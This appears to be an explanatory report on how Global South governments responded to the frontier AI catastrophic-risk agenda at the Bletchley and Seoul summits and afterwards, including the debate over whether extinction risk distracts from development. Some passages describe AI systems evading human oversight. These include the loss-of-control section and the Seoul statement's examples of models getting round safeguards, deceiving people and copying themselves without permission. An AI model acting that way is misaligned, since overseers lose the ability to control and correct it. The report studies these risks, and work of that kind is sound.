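# How Global South governments have received the frontier AI catastrophic-risk agenda, 2023 to 2026

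## Frontier AI risk, the Global South and how governments show their position

Since November 2023, a series of international summits has asked governments to treat the most capable artificial intelligence models as a possible source of catastrophe. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, make these models. Most of the governments at the summits have no such company at home, and many came to AI policy worried instead about who gets the computing power, skills and investment. Rules on these models can apply worldwide only if states such as Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia accept them. So far, their positions are less clear than a list of signatures suggests.

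### Frontier AI and the routes to catastrophe

The term "frontier AI" entered diplomacy at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, applies it to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and to some narrower systems that could do comparable harm. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from drafting a letter to writing software. The frontier moves as models improve, and staying at it is expensive. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites an estimate that training a leading model will cost a billion dollars by 2027.

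Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale. Governments and researchers discuss three main ways this could happen: misuse, accident and loss of control.

In a misuse case, a model gives someone who wants to do harm the knowledge or labour they lacked. The usual examples are biological weapons and cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review that the Bletchley governments initiated and more than 100 experts guided, records that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

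An accident is harm that nobody intends. AI systems invent facts and write faulty code. The danger grows with agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, because a person has less time to step in before a mistake takes effect. Such a mistake would be catastrophic only if something large, such as a power grid, depended on the system that made it.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The evidence for this route is the most disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on research published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement on what safety researchers should study, expressed more concern. It cites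 cases in which AI systems used limited abilities to undermine human control, and says that highly autonomous systems may be "an imminent concern" given some early signs. Two months later, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found such scenarios only weakly plausible on present evidence, which it said justified continued monitoring and a clear separation between this risk and misuse.

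Separating loss-of-control risks from misuse risks helps in interpreting governments' positions. A minister who doubts that machines will escape human control may still worry seriously about AI-assisted attacks on banks or ports, and the evidence for that worry is stronger.

Existential risk is narrower than catastrophic risk. It concerns human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. An engineered epidemic that killed a million people would be a catastrophe, but societies could recover from it. A loss of control over AI can also be catastrophic without being existential. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its scheme on the difference between scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly and those in which it is impossible, and adds that even the impossible cases would not always end in extinction. Some would leave people alive in a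 world they no longer direct. The Bletchley Declaration mentions "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but not extinction or existential risk, so governments did not accept the stronger claim by signing it.

### The Global South and who speaks for it

"Global South" is a political label for the developing and emerging states of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Middle East. Okolo and Raji prefer "Global Majority", which they define by socioeconomic marginalisation and racialisation, and in which they include the Pacific islands. China is hard to place under either term because it votes and negotiates alongside developing states at the UN but is one of the two countries where companies build frontier models.

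*Geopolitics of AI*, a tracker by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI development, puts 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, as of October 2026. The rest of the world, including Europe, Japan, India, the Gulf, Africa and Latin America, has the remaining 18% or so.

A few states in the Global South build AI models, but most buy them. India has substantial technical talent and companies that train their own models. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have used state funds to pay for Arabic-language and general-purpose models. Over half of working-age adults in the Emirates use AI, according to an estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a rate that few rich countries match. In many lower-income economies the figure is under 10%. A country that can build a model may still be some way from building a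 frontier model. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Its chart covers only selected places, so India and the Gulf states may also have produced some. Private AI investment is also much larger in the United States, at $285.9 billion in 2025. Saudi Arabia ranked tenth in the world with $2.03 billion, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE, Saudi Arabia leadership highlighted in Stanford AI Index*.

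*Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) cites industry listings of about 256 data centres in Africa, 64 of them in South Africa, compared with 540 in the United Kingdom. African firms and researchers have therefore rented computing power abroad, usually in Europe or the United States, which has caused delays, added data-transfer charges and weakened their legal control over their own data. Governments in this position depend on foreign companies' decisions, including decisions about safety, and have few ways to check them.

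Four groups often speak for these states, though none of them speaks for all:

- The Group of 77 is the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN. It has more than 130 members and usually issues joint positions with China.
- The African Union has 55 members. Its Executive Council endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024.
- ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, has had eleven members since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. It works by consensus and published a voluntary guide to AI governance in February 2024.
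- BRICS began with Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa and has since taken in Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia.

A joint statement from any of these groups is a compromise, so it is weak evidence of any one member's position. Kenya may accept wording that Egypt wanted, and Russia's interests shape what BRICS publishes even though Russia is not a developing state in the usual sense.

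### How much a government's act reveals

Political scientists distinguish cheap talk from costly signals. If a government that fears catastrophic AI and one that thinks the fear is overblown would both gladly perform the same act, an observer cannot use that act to tell them apart. The act is informative only if the unconvinced government would find it too costly. The table ranks seven kinds of evidence by how costly they usually are.

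| Act | What it costs the government | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | A little of a minister's time; a successor can drop the line | Whether any official works on the subject |
| Endorsement of a declaration | Clearance by the foreign ministry; no legal duty follows | Which paragraphs the government cared about |
| Co-sponsorship of a UN draft | Early, public association with the text and its lead sponsor | Whether it backs the text or the sponsor |
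| Recorded vote | A yes, no or abstention that allies and rivals can see | Whether it would pay to carry the text out |
| National strategy | Months of staff work and a yardstick for critics at home | Whether a budget follows |
| Law | Parliamentary time, industry opposition, enforceable duties | Whether a regulator can apply it |
| Staffed and funded body | Salaries and equipment, every year | Whether its mandate includes catastrophic risk |

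Most of the evidence of governments' positions consists of endorsements, which are easy to give. The UK government's press release on the Bletchley summit named Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the "countries endorsing the Declaration". The Declaration itself ends with a list headed only "The countries represented were", which New Zealand joined almost a year later. The text would have suited governments with different priorities. It warns of catastrophic harm but also welcomes help for developing countries in building AI capacity, and it qualifies its promises to act with phrases such as "as appropriate" and references to national circumstances. A government could have signed because of the development language, to keep good relations with the host or to get a seat at the next meeting.

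Refusing to sign a declaration can reveal more about a government's position than signing it, because refusing is awkward. Some sixty countries signed the Paris AI summit declaration in February 2025, but observers learned more from the refusals of the United States and the United Kingdom than from most of the signatures.

The UN General Assembly often passes resolutions by consensus, without a vote, so a state that dislikes a text can let it through without going on record. In these cases, co-sponsorship is the best available sign of active support. When a state calls for a recorded vote, the result is more informative because it also shows which states abstained.

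Acts that take governments more effort also need careful interpretation. Stanford HAI warns that its count of national AI strategies measures policy intent, not progress, which matters because more than half of the new strategies in 2024 came from emerging economies. Four AI bills in Nigeria, merged into one, were still not law in December 2024, having reached only their second reading. Governments may also help draft a treaty without signing it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in drafting the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international agreement on the subject, but Okolo and Raji found that neither they nor any other Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025.

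Even a funded AI institute may work on problems other than catastrophic risk. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, whereas the American equivalent concentrates on weapons of mass destruction and cybersecurity. A new institute that worked only on local-language chatbots, for example, would be proof that a government takes AI seriously, but not evidence of its position on catastrophic risk.

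The same expense is also harder for a poorer government to bear. A finance ministry that struggles to pay nurses will not fund a laboratory to test foreign models, however worried its officials are, so the lack of an institute is weak evidence that a government is indifferent. The ranking works best for comparing one government's actions over time, or the actions of governments with similar wealth.

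### Four tests of local legitimacy

Governments can sign up to an international norm that has no legitimacy in their own countries. A norm has local legitimacy when a country's government and public accept it as fairly made and useful to them. Local officials usually reword international norms to fit purposes they already have. Four tests help to show whether a frontier-safety norm has gained local legitimacy.

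**Participation in making the norm.** A country may have helped write the norm or received a finished text. Okolo and Raji argue that inclusion requires a significant role in originating agreements, and that invitations to the sidelines or to sign after drafting has ended do not count. The research centre Research ICT Africa similarly distinguishes strategic from symbolic participation in *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*. Participation alone does not establish a government's position, as the five Latin American drafters of the Council of Europe convention show.

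Research ICT Africa objects that safety discussions often focus on frontier risks and ignore AI-enabled hate, discrimination and damage to elections in its region. The African Union's strategy has similar priorities. Its four risk categories are environmental risks, system-level risks such as bias, structural risks such as unemployment, and risks to African values. The best reply to this objection is that a pandemic or a large cyberattack would spread beyond the countries that build the models, and poorer health systems would probably cope worse. This supports concern about misuse, but it is less persuasive to a ministry that has to choose between addressing present harms and preparing for a distant danger.

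**Fairness of burdens.** The Bletchley Declaration assigns a "particularly strong responsibility" to those who develop frontier AI, which suits countries that do not. Other safety measures would burden those countries. Restrictions on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, are the clearest case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says these models most benefit actors with few resources, but also that nobody can recall them after release and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. A rule against releasing dangerous open-weight models might be sensible, but it would burden a university in Nairobi more than a company in California.

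A country needs trained staff, access to the models and enough computing power to run an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do and how it fails. Stanford HAI counts two state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in South Asia in 2025, three in the Middle East and North Africa and eight in Latin America and the Caribbean, against 44 in Europe and Central Asia. These figures cover only large machines suited to training advanced models, and testing needs far less computing power. But a government that cannot test models at all must rely on what the developer or another state tells it. It can endorse a norm that leaves it in that position, but it cannot apply the norm itself.

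### Dates

- **November 2023:** the United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- **May 2024:** South Korea and the United Kingdom host the Seoul summit.
- **March and July 2024:** the UN General Assembly adopts two resolutions on AI, the first on a US draft and the second on a Chinese one.
- **February 2025:** France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- **April 2025:** Rwanda hosts the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali.
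- **July 2025:** BRICS leaders meet in Rio de Janeiro.
- **August 2025:** the General Assembly creates a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- **February 2026:** India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- **July 2026:** the UN dialogue meets for the first time, in Geneva, an event covered in Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).
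- **September to November 2026:** governments, some from the Global South, call for control of frontier AI.
- **2027:** the UN dialogue is due to meet again, in New York.
- **21 and 22 June 2027:** Switzerland hosts the next AI summit in Geneva, with prosperity for all and trustworthy, safe use as its two priorities, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*.
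- **2028:** the United Arab Emirates takes over as host, as reported in Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

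## The Bletchley and Seoul summits, 2023 and 2024

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, ten Global South governments signed a statement that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The ministers who spoke for them there talked mostly about deepfakes, elections, jobs, skills, and who gets to write the rules. Six months later, at the Seoul summit, nine of the ten signed a more detailed text on severe risks, and Mexico joined them.

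### The wording of the Bletchley Declaration

The Declaration, as published by the UK government, warns of a "potential" for catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional". Signing this warning committed a government to rather little. It gives no probability or date. It covers only frontier models, so signatories took no view on the AI already used in their hospitals or police stations. It also includes both deliberate and unintentional harm, so governments could sign it whether they feared terrorists using AI to design a virus or machines escaping human control.

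The signatories traced these risks to intentional misuse and to problems with controlling AI systems and aligning them with human intent. They expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier systems might amplify disinformation. Mentioning disinformation probably widened the text's appeal, because a government with no view on engineered viruses could still worry about disinformation in an upcoming election.

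The Bletchley Declaration discusses frontier risk only from its fourth paragraph. The first three cover opportunities in health, education, food security and clean energy, the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and everyday risks such as bias and loss of privacy. The signatories also stress the importance of bridging the digital divide, the gap in access to digital technology between people and between countries. They welcome efforts to build capacity and "address the development gap", and agree that countries should consider the case for regulation that favours innovation. Together with the allowance for national circumstances, that could reassure a ministry that feared importing British or European rules.

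Two other promises probably mattered to states outside the usual Western groupings. The signatories said repeatedly that they would work through existing international forums, which suits governments that prefer the UN, and they promised to extend their cooperation to more countries.

The Declaration's development passages are weaker than its risk passages. On frontier risk, the governments "resolve" to intensify their cooperation, and they set a two-part agenda of building shared scientific evidence about the risks and national policies to deal with them. Neither part offers developing countries skills, chips or money. On development, the governments "welcome" helpful approaches. The text therefore gave developing countries several reasons to feel comfortable signing, but no promise they could hold anyone to.

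### Who was there and how the summit ran

The Global South signatories of the Bletchley Declaration were Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. China also signed, as did Singapore and Türkiye, which some definitions of the Global South include. Only three of the 28 countries were African, as Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'* (2023) pointed out.

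The UK chose whom to invite, so the absence of South Africa or Egypt is no evidence of what those governments thought. Practical barriers further limited who could attend. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary published by the University of Southampton, mentions UK visa waits that averaged three weeks worldwide and the difficulty of paying for travel. It also argues that the agenda's focus on existential and catastrophic risk, partly due to the influence of US technology companies, worsened the problem of inclusion. Amnesty International made a similar complaint in PoliticsHome's *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, an early form of the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

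Eight roundtables took up most of the first day. Their chairs were ministers or experts from Canada, China, Singapore, the UK and a few research organisations, and none represented an African, Latin American or South Asian government. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects the chairs' summaries. Participants in the loss-of-control session, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out for future models. They also raised the possibility of pausing some aspects of frontier development. Participants in the session on AI in society described an "existential threat" to democracy, human rights, fairness and equality. People at Bletchley were therefore already disputing which AI risks were gravest, and the Declaration's broad wording let them all sign.

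Participants in several discussions raised developing countries' concerns. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), they noted that these countries may lack the technology needed to build AI but will still feel its effects. Some put access to data and compute among the most critical needs. The summary attributes few of these remarks to a particular country, and it lists equity last among eight topics for future meetings, after election interference and off-switches for critical infrastructure.

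### What ministers said at Bletchley

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then India's minister of state for electronics and IT, told the opening plenary that governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation for ten to fifteen years, which had led to the toxicity, misinformation and weaponisation of social media. He said India did not want to repeat this with AI. According to a news agency report of the speech in ThePrint, *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023), he also cited Prime Minister Narendra Modi's view that a coalition of nations, rather than one or two countries, should shape the future of technology.

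He called for stronger rules, but the danger he had in mind was a repeat of social media. His programme included the session on misuse of frontier models, though, which covered biological and cyber threats. On the second day he was scheduled to speak about disinformation and electoral security. IndiaAI (2023), the government's AI portal, summed up his message as safety and trust for users and accountability for platforms. Its account of the Declaration mentions aligning AI with human intentions and exploring AI's full potential, but not catastrophic harm.

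Indonesia's deputy minister of communication and informatics, Nezar Patria, spoke of threats to humanity. According to the national news agency ANTARA (2023), he named faulty algorithms and human bias, deepfakes, phishing, copyright disputes, job losses and threats to data privacy. None of these is catastrophic in the sense used in the Bletchley Declaration.

He was also openly dissatisfied with the process, although Indonesia endorsed the text at the same meeting and he thanked the UK warmly. According to a second ANTARA report (2023), he proposed that communiqués on AI safety come out of open discussions to which all countries are invited, and that the summit become a global platform like the meetings of the UN or the G20. He also asked for technology transfer, for global companies to work with local industry, and for respect for differences in countries' capacity and outlook.

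On the day governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration, the UK announced an £80 million ($100 million) collaboration on AI for development with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners. Britain contributed £38 million. The UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023) lists aims including at least eight responsible-AI laboratories at African universities, help with regulation for at least ten countries, and AI that works in 46 African languages. The money was to go first to sub-Saharan Africa, and the release specifically mentions research training and datasets in Nigeria and support for innovators in Kenya.

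Ministers from all three African signatories were quoted in that release. Kenya's Eliud Owallo hoped that developing countries would not fall behind, although he also mentioned better preparedness for risks. Rwanda's Paula Ingabire wanted Africans to produce AI as well as consume it. Nigeria's Bosun Tijani spoke of creating value from AI and of working with "long-standing allies". Ministers would be expected to talk about development in a press release about development money, so these quotations are poor evidence of what the three governments thought about frontier risk. Tijani's speech to the summit is better evidence, and it had the same balance. Condia reported that he called AI a historic opportunity for global development and then added that its development must be safe, ethical and inclusive.

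Nigerian headlines differed in emphasis. TheCable's *ICYMI* reported the communications ministry's statement on the $100 million partnership under a headline about Nigeria joining it. The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigeria, UK, China in global effort to avoid catastrophic AI harm* emphasizes risk in its headline, but the article also covers drug discovery and the minister's hope of creating 50,000 jobs through AI by 2030.

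According to Condia, Rwanda had adopted a national AI policy in April 2023 and set aside about $76.5 million for it over five years, while Kenya and Nigeria had no official AI strategy. But two months before the summit, Kenya had stopped Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scanned people's eyeballs, from signing up new customers while the government investigated privacy and security concerns.

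Brazil's view at Bletchley is the hardest to establish. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) lists Brazil first among the endorsing countries it names, but the foreign officials it quotes are French and South Korean. The closest public remark by a responsible minister came in April 2024, when Luciana Santos, the science and technology minister, gave an interview published on the G20 (2024) website during Brazil's presidency. She called for a "safety net" among Global South countries, by which she meant cooperation against inequality and regional imbalance.

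### Severe risks and thresholds at Seoul

The Seoul summit met on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its hosts had put innovation and inclusivity on the agenda alongside safety, and the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), agreed on the second day, has a heading for each. Ministers wrote of "severe" risks and did not use the word "catastrophic". Despite the milder adjective, the statement is more demanding than anything in the Bletchley text, because the ministers described what a dangerous model might do.

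The ministers gave two examples of severe risks. A model could meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission. The ministers of India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all agreed that the second risk, a loss-of-control scenario, could be severe. They also called for more empirical data on models that act with little supervision.

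Ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe without appropriate mitigations, and to define the capabilities that could push a model over them. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They suggested judging a model by its capabilities and limits, its safeguards, its likely uses and misuses, and the setting in which people would use it. A government without a large testing laboratory could contribute on the last two, since Nigerian officials know more than British officials about how Nigerians will use a chatbot.

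The statement divides responsibility in a way that suits countries with no frontier developer. Ministers recognised an increasing role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", which imposed nothing on most Global South signatories in 2024. They also recognised a role in setting up frameworks for frontier models that are commercially or publicly available in their countries. This applies to Kenya and Indonesia, where people use foreign models every day. The ministers set no deadline or minimum content for these frameworks.

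The inclusivity section repeats much of Bletchley's development language and goes a little further. Ministers wanted the benefits of AI shared equitably, backed joint research and training with developing countries, and encouraged those countries to take part in international discussions. In the safety section, they made a more interesting concession by accepting that testing methods must take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. A test run only in English may miss a failure that appears in Swahili. The ministers also planned to share good practice and test data through AI safety institutes "or other relevant institutions", which allowed for states without such an institute.

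The closing announcement, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, quotes the British and South Korean ministers and no one from the Global South. *The Seoul AI summit should put local capacity at the heart* (2024), published by the London policy institute Chatham House, noted that Britain had coupled its safety agenda with the development programme and urged it to give poorer countries more control over the technology. It cited Rwanda, which had handed many primary health services to Babylon, a British digital health company, for ten years. Babylon's financial difficulties in 2023 disrupted some of those services. A health ministry with that experience has good reason to see dependence on a foreign supplier as a safety problem.

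### The two lists compared

Twenty-five countries and the European Union endorsed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Three other countries endorsed the declaration but did not sign the statement, and two countries that had not been at Bletchley signed the statement.

| | Bletchley and Seoul | Bletchley only | Seoul only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global South | Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Brazil | Mexico |
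| Depends on the definition | Singapore, Türkiye | China | None |
| Other | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom, United States, European Union | Ireland | New Zealand, which joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024 |

Britain's announcement says that China took part in Seoul in person and joined the discussions on safety, but does not explain why China did not sign. It does not mention Brazil or Ireland.

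Brazil's absence at Seoul is weak evidence of a change in policy. A clash of dates or slow clearance in Brasília would explain the missing name equally well. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva did say at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that no such forum could replace the universality of the UN, as ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance* reported. But he was speaking 21 months after Seoul, about the forums in general, and while attending one of them. Brazil also never withdrew from the Bletchley Declaration. The Brazilian research group Data Privacy Brasil (2026) describes the summits as loosely institutionalised events that work to some extent like a "diplomatic fair". Missing one therefore does not amount to withdrawing from anything.

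### A smaller group at both summits

On the second day at Bletchley, leaders from a smaller group met the heads of AI companies to agree a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. The group consisted of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants, and India, Brazil and the African signatories are not among them. At Seoul the same ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' text, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. Ministers from the wider group signed their own statement the next day.

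The companies in the room were American, British and French, so seven of the ten governments had no home company there. The guest list therefore does not fit a defence Britain might have offered, that testing concerns the countries where developers are based. India had as good a claim to a place as Australia or Italy on that criterion. It also had a large technical workforce and was about to chair the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body.

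### The scientific report

Of the decisions made at Bletchley, commissioning a research review gave Global South governments their most regular role in the subject. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* says the governments agreed that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would lead a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. He was to chair a writing group of academics, supported by an advisory panel with "representatives from participating countries", according to the UK government's summary. That wording gave a place to all ten Global South signatories at Bletchley, including Brazil.

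The project became the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim edition was out by the Seoul summit, where ministers resolved to support later editions. Advising on a report gives a government less influence than drafting a declaration, because the scientists decide what the evidence shows. But a ministry with few AI specialists gets an account of the research that does not come from a company or a single foreign government.

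The 2026 edition's findings on unequal AI use and open-weight models bear directly on developing countries, and officials can cite whichever findings support their case. In May 2026 Patria listed security, ethics, disinformation and the concentration of technological power as challenges. ANTARA's *Indonesia pushes for public protection in AI development* (2026) linked these challenges to the report, which it described as backed by more than 30 countries. Two and a half years after Bletchley, Patria's list still consisted mostly of harms to society, but security now came first.

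### Agreement or the price of a seat

Governments may have signed because they agreed that frontier AI might cause a catastrophe, or in return for an invitation, goodwill and perhaps funding.

The evidence that Global South governments agreed with the catastrophic-risk agenda is stronger than sceptics usually allow. Nine of them signed both summit texts within six months, and the second was more explicit about loss of control than the first. A foreign ministry that thought the idea absurd would have had reason to object to the sentence about AI systems that replicate themselves. Neither published text includes a reservation by any signatory. According to the host's summary, all the countries at Bletchley also welcomed the scientific report.

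Most signatories, however, had little to lose by signing. In *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration's Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Castro complained that the United States had the most to lose, because the vast majority of signatories had no frontier company that future rules would affect. He wrongly treated the Declaration as an endorsement of existential risk, but he was right that most signatories had less at stake, and this is especially true of the Global South. A Kenyan minister could accept strict thresholds for models built in California without facing complaints from industry at home.

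Ministers' public statements also favour the price reading. In the remarks that their governments and the press reported, none of them dwelt on engineered pandemics or machines beyond human control. This suggests that the risk ranked low among their priorities. It does not show that they disbelieved it, since a minister with a few minutes to speak will use them for whatever matters most at home, and a government can believe both that a danger is real and that others should deal with it.

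The view that governments signed the Declaration in exchange for other benefits fits some countries better than others. It is most persuasive for Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, because the UK announced new funding on the day they signed, although nothing in the announcement made the money conditional on signing. It is weaker for India, which any host of a global AI summit would have had to invite, and whose minister argued for regulation more firmly than the Declaration did. Indonesia took part but criticized the forum. If any of these countries hoped to gain influence over frontier models, they gained little, because the testing talks went ahead without them.

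## The argument that extinction risk distracts from development, and the replies

Before the Bletchley summit opened, more than 100 civil society organisations called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, they objected to its narrow focus on speculative risks, the dominance of big technology firms and the exclusion of the workers and communities AI affects most. That week Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, predicted that the summit would appeal only to a narrow set of countries. Ten Global South governments endorsed the Declaration, so the prediction held up poorly, but the criticism has persisted.

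People who call extinction risk a distraction are usually making one or more of four claims:

- Attention and money go to speculative harms.
- Safety rules on open models, chips or licences would block latecomers.
- The safety agenda leaves out harms that people already suffer.
- The companies and countries that set the agenda also profit from it.

A minister can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others. India's government drew on a softer version of the objection that extinction risk distracts from development when it hosted the AI summit in February 2026. The word "extinction" does not appear in the Bletchley Declaration, so using it overstates the agenda that critics were objecting to.

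### Attention and money

In February 2025, the Māori researcher Ben Kereopa-Yorke said the AI safety movement had failed by "ignoring present harms and chasing undefined futures". He was speaking at *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*, a webinar with speakers on five regions organized by Brookings, a Washington think tank. Pacific countries were facing rising seas and water shortages, and he warned against wasting their remaining resources on the movement's concerns.

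The argument is that poor countries have little money and few officials who understand AI, and that extinction is speculative while floods, fraud and bad schools are certain. On this view, a poor country that spends money or officials' time on preventing extinction gives up something more useful.

Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's communications minister, took a milder line after attending the Bletchley summit. In African Business' *Bosun Tijani* (2024), he said AI raised "serious safety issues that we can't compromise on" and could "pull nations down", but that Africans could not be so scared of it that they failed to use it. Attending the summit does not appear to have stopped him from spending on development. His ministry had funded 45 AI research projects in his first four months, was about to announce ten demonstration projects in agriculture, and planned to train three million people in technical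 skills.

The fullest reply from African researchers is *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024). Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, a research group that works on AI safety in Africa. He and his co-authors use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. They concede that poverty, conflict and weak institutions already consume most of these governments' attention, but argue that the same problems would make advanced AI more dangerous in their countries, and describe six ways this could happen.

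Advanced AI could harm developing countries in several ways. Many of them grew by selling cheap labour, and companies may bring call-centre and IT work home once AI can do it. Wars could become deadlier if outside powers supply AI weapons to armed groups, as several states have been accused of doing with drones in Sudan. Rulers could use AI agents for surveillance and repression that once needed large numbers of people, some of whom might have refused orders. People could be easier to manipulate where trust in AI is high and schooling is limited. Models trained mostly on Western data could push local cultures aside. Finally, AI systems with goals that conflict with human welfare could cause mass death, possibly extinction.

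Only the last of these is the extinction scenario. The other five are development problems, so Abungu and colleagues are in effect arguing that a finance ministry cannot treat development and advanced AI as competing budget items. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, published an essay making a similar argument. The essay treats weapons built in the North and used in the South, and the collapse of offshored work, as existential hazards for people in the South.

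Some of the argument's six parts are better supported than others. The job-loss case rests on published economic research, and even a reader who thinks extinction is fantasy can accept it. The manipulation case relies on studies that link schooling with resistance to misinformation, and the paper says only that the same "could largely be true" of manipulation by AI. For mass death, the paper relies on general arguments about AI alignment and adds that the deaths would be unjust, because people would die from a technology that other countries built and mainly benefited from.

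Abungu and colleagues recommend that governments appoint expert study groups on highly capable AI, cover it in national policy, and form coalitions to press the leading companies and Western states. These steps cost little, which weakens the objection that work on extinction risk takes money from development. Expert time is a tighter constraint than money. Abungu and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no regulator in the Global South had yet investigated the use of AI in its own society. If a ministry with three AI specialists assigns one to study loss of control, it has only two left for other AI work.

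Philosophers have also examined the more general argument that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from newspaper and blog pieces. In this reconstruction, such talk distracts because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns companies' public statements and politicians' bills towards the future.

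They found weak support for the claim that alarm about extinction risk drove investment in AI. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they argued that ChatGPT is the simpler explanation because it set off both the investment and the alarm. Extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risk, so they are not neutral in this dispute, but their point about ChatGPT does not depend on this affiliation.

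Britain announced an AI-for-development programme at the Bletchley summit, which counts against the claim that the safety agenda took money from poorer countries. But this is a single case, and Britain might have spent the money anyway.

### Experiments on displaced attention

Researchers can test whether fear of extinction crowds out nearer worries, at least in individuals. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Two included only Americans, and the other included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.

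Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely and how serious each outcome would be.

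The existential headlines raised participants' belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result at the edge of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The drop did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Participants also considered immediate harms from AI more likely than existential ones.

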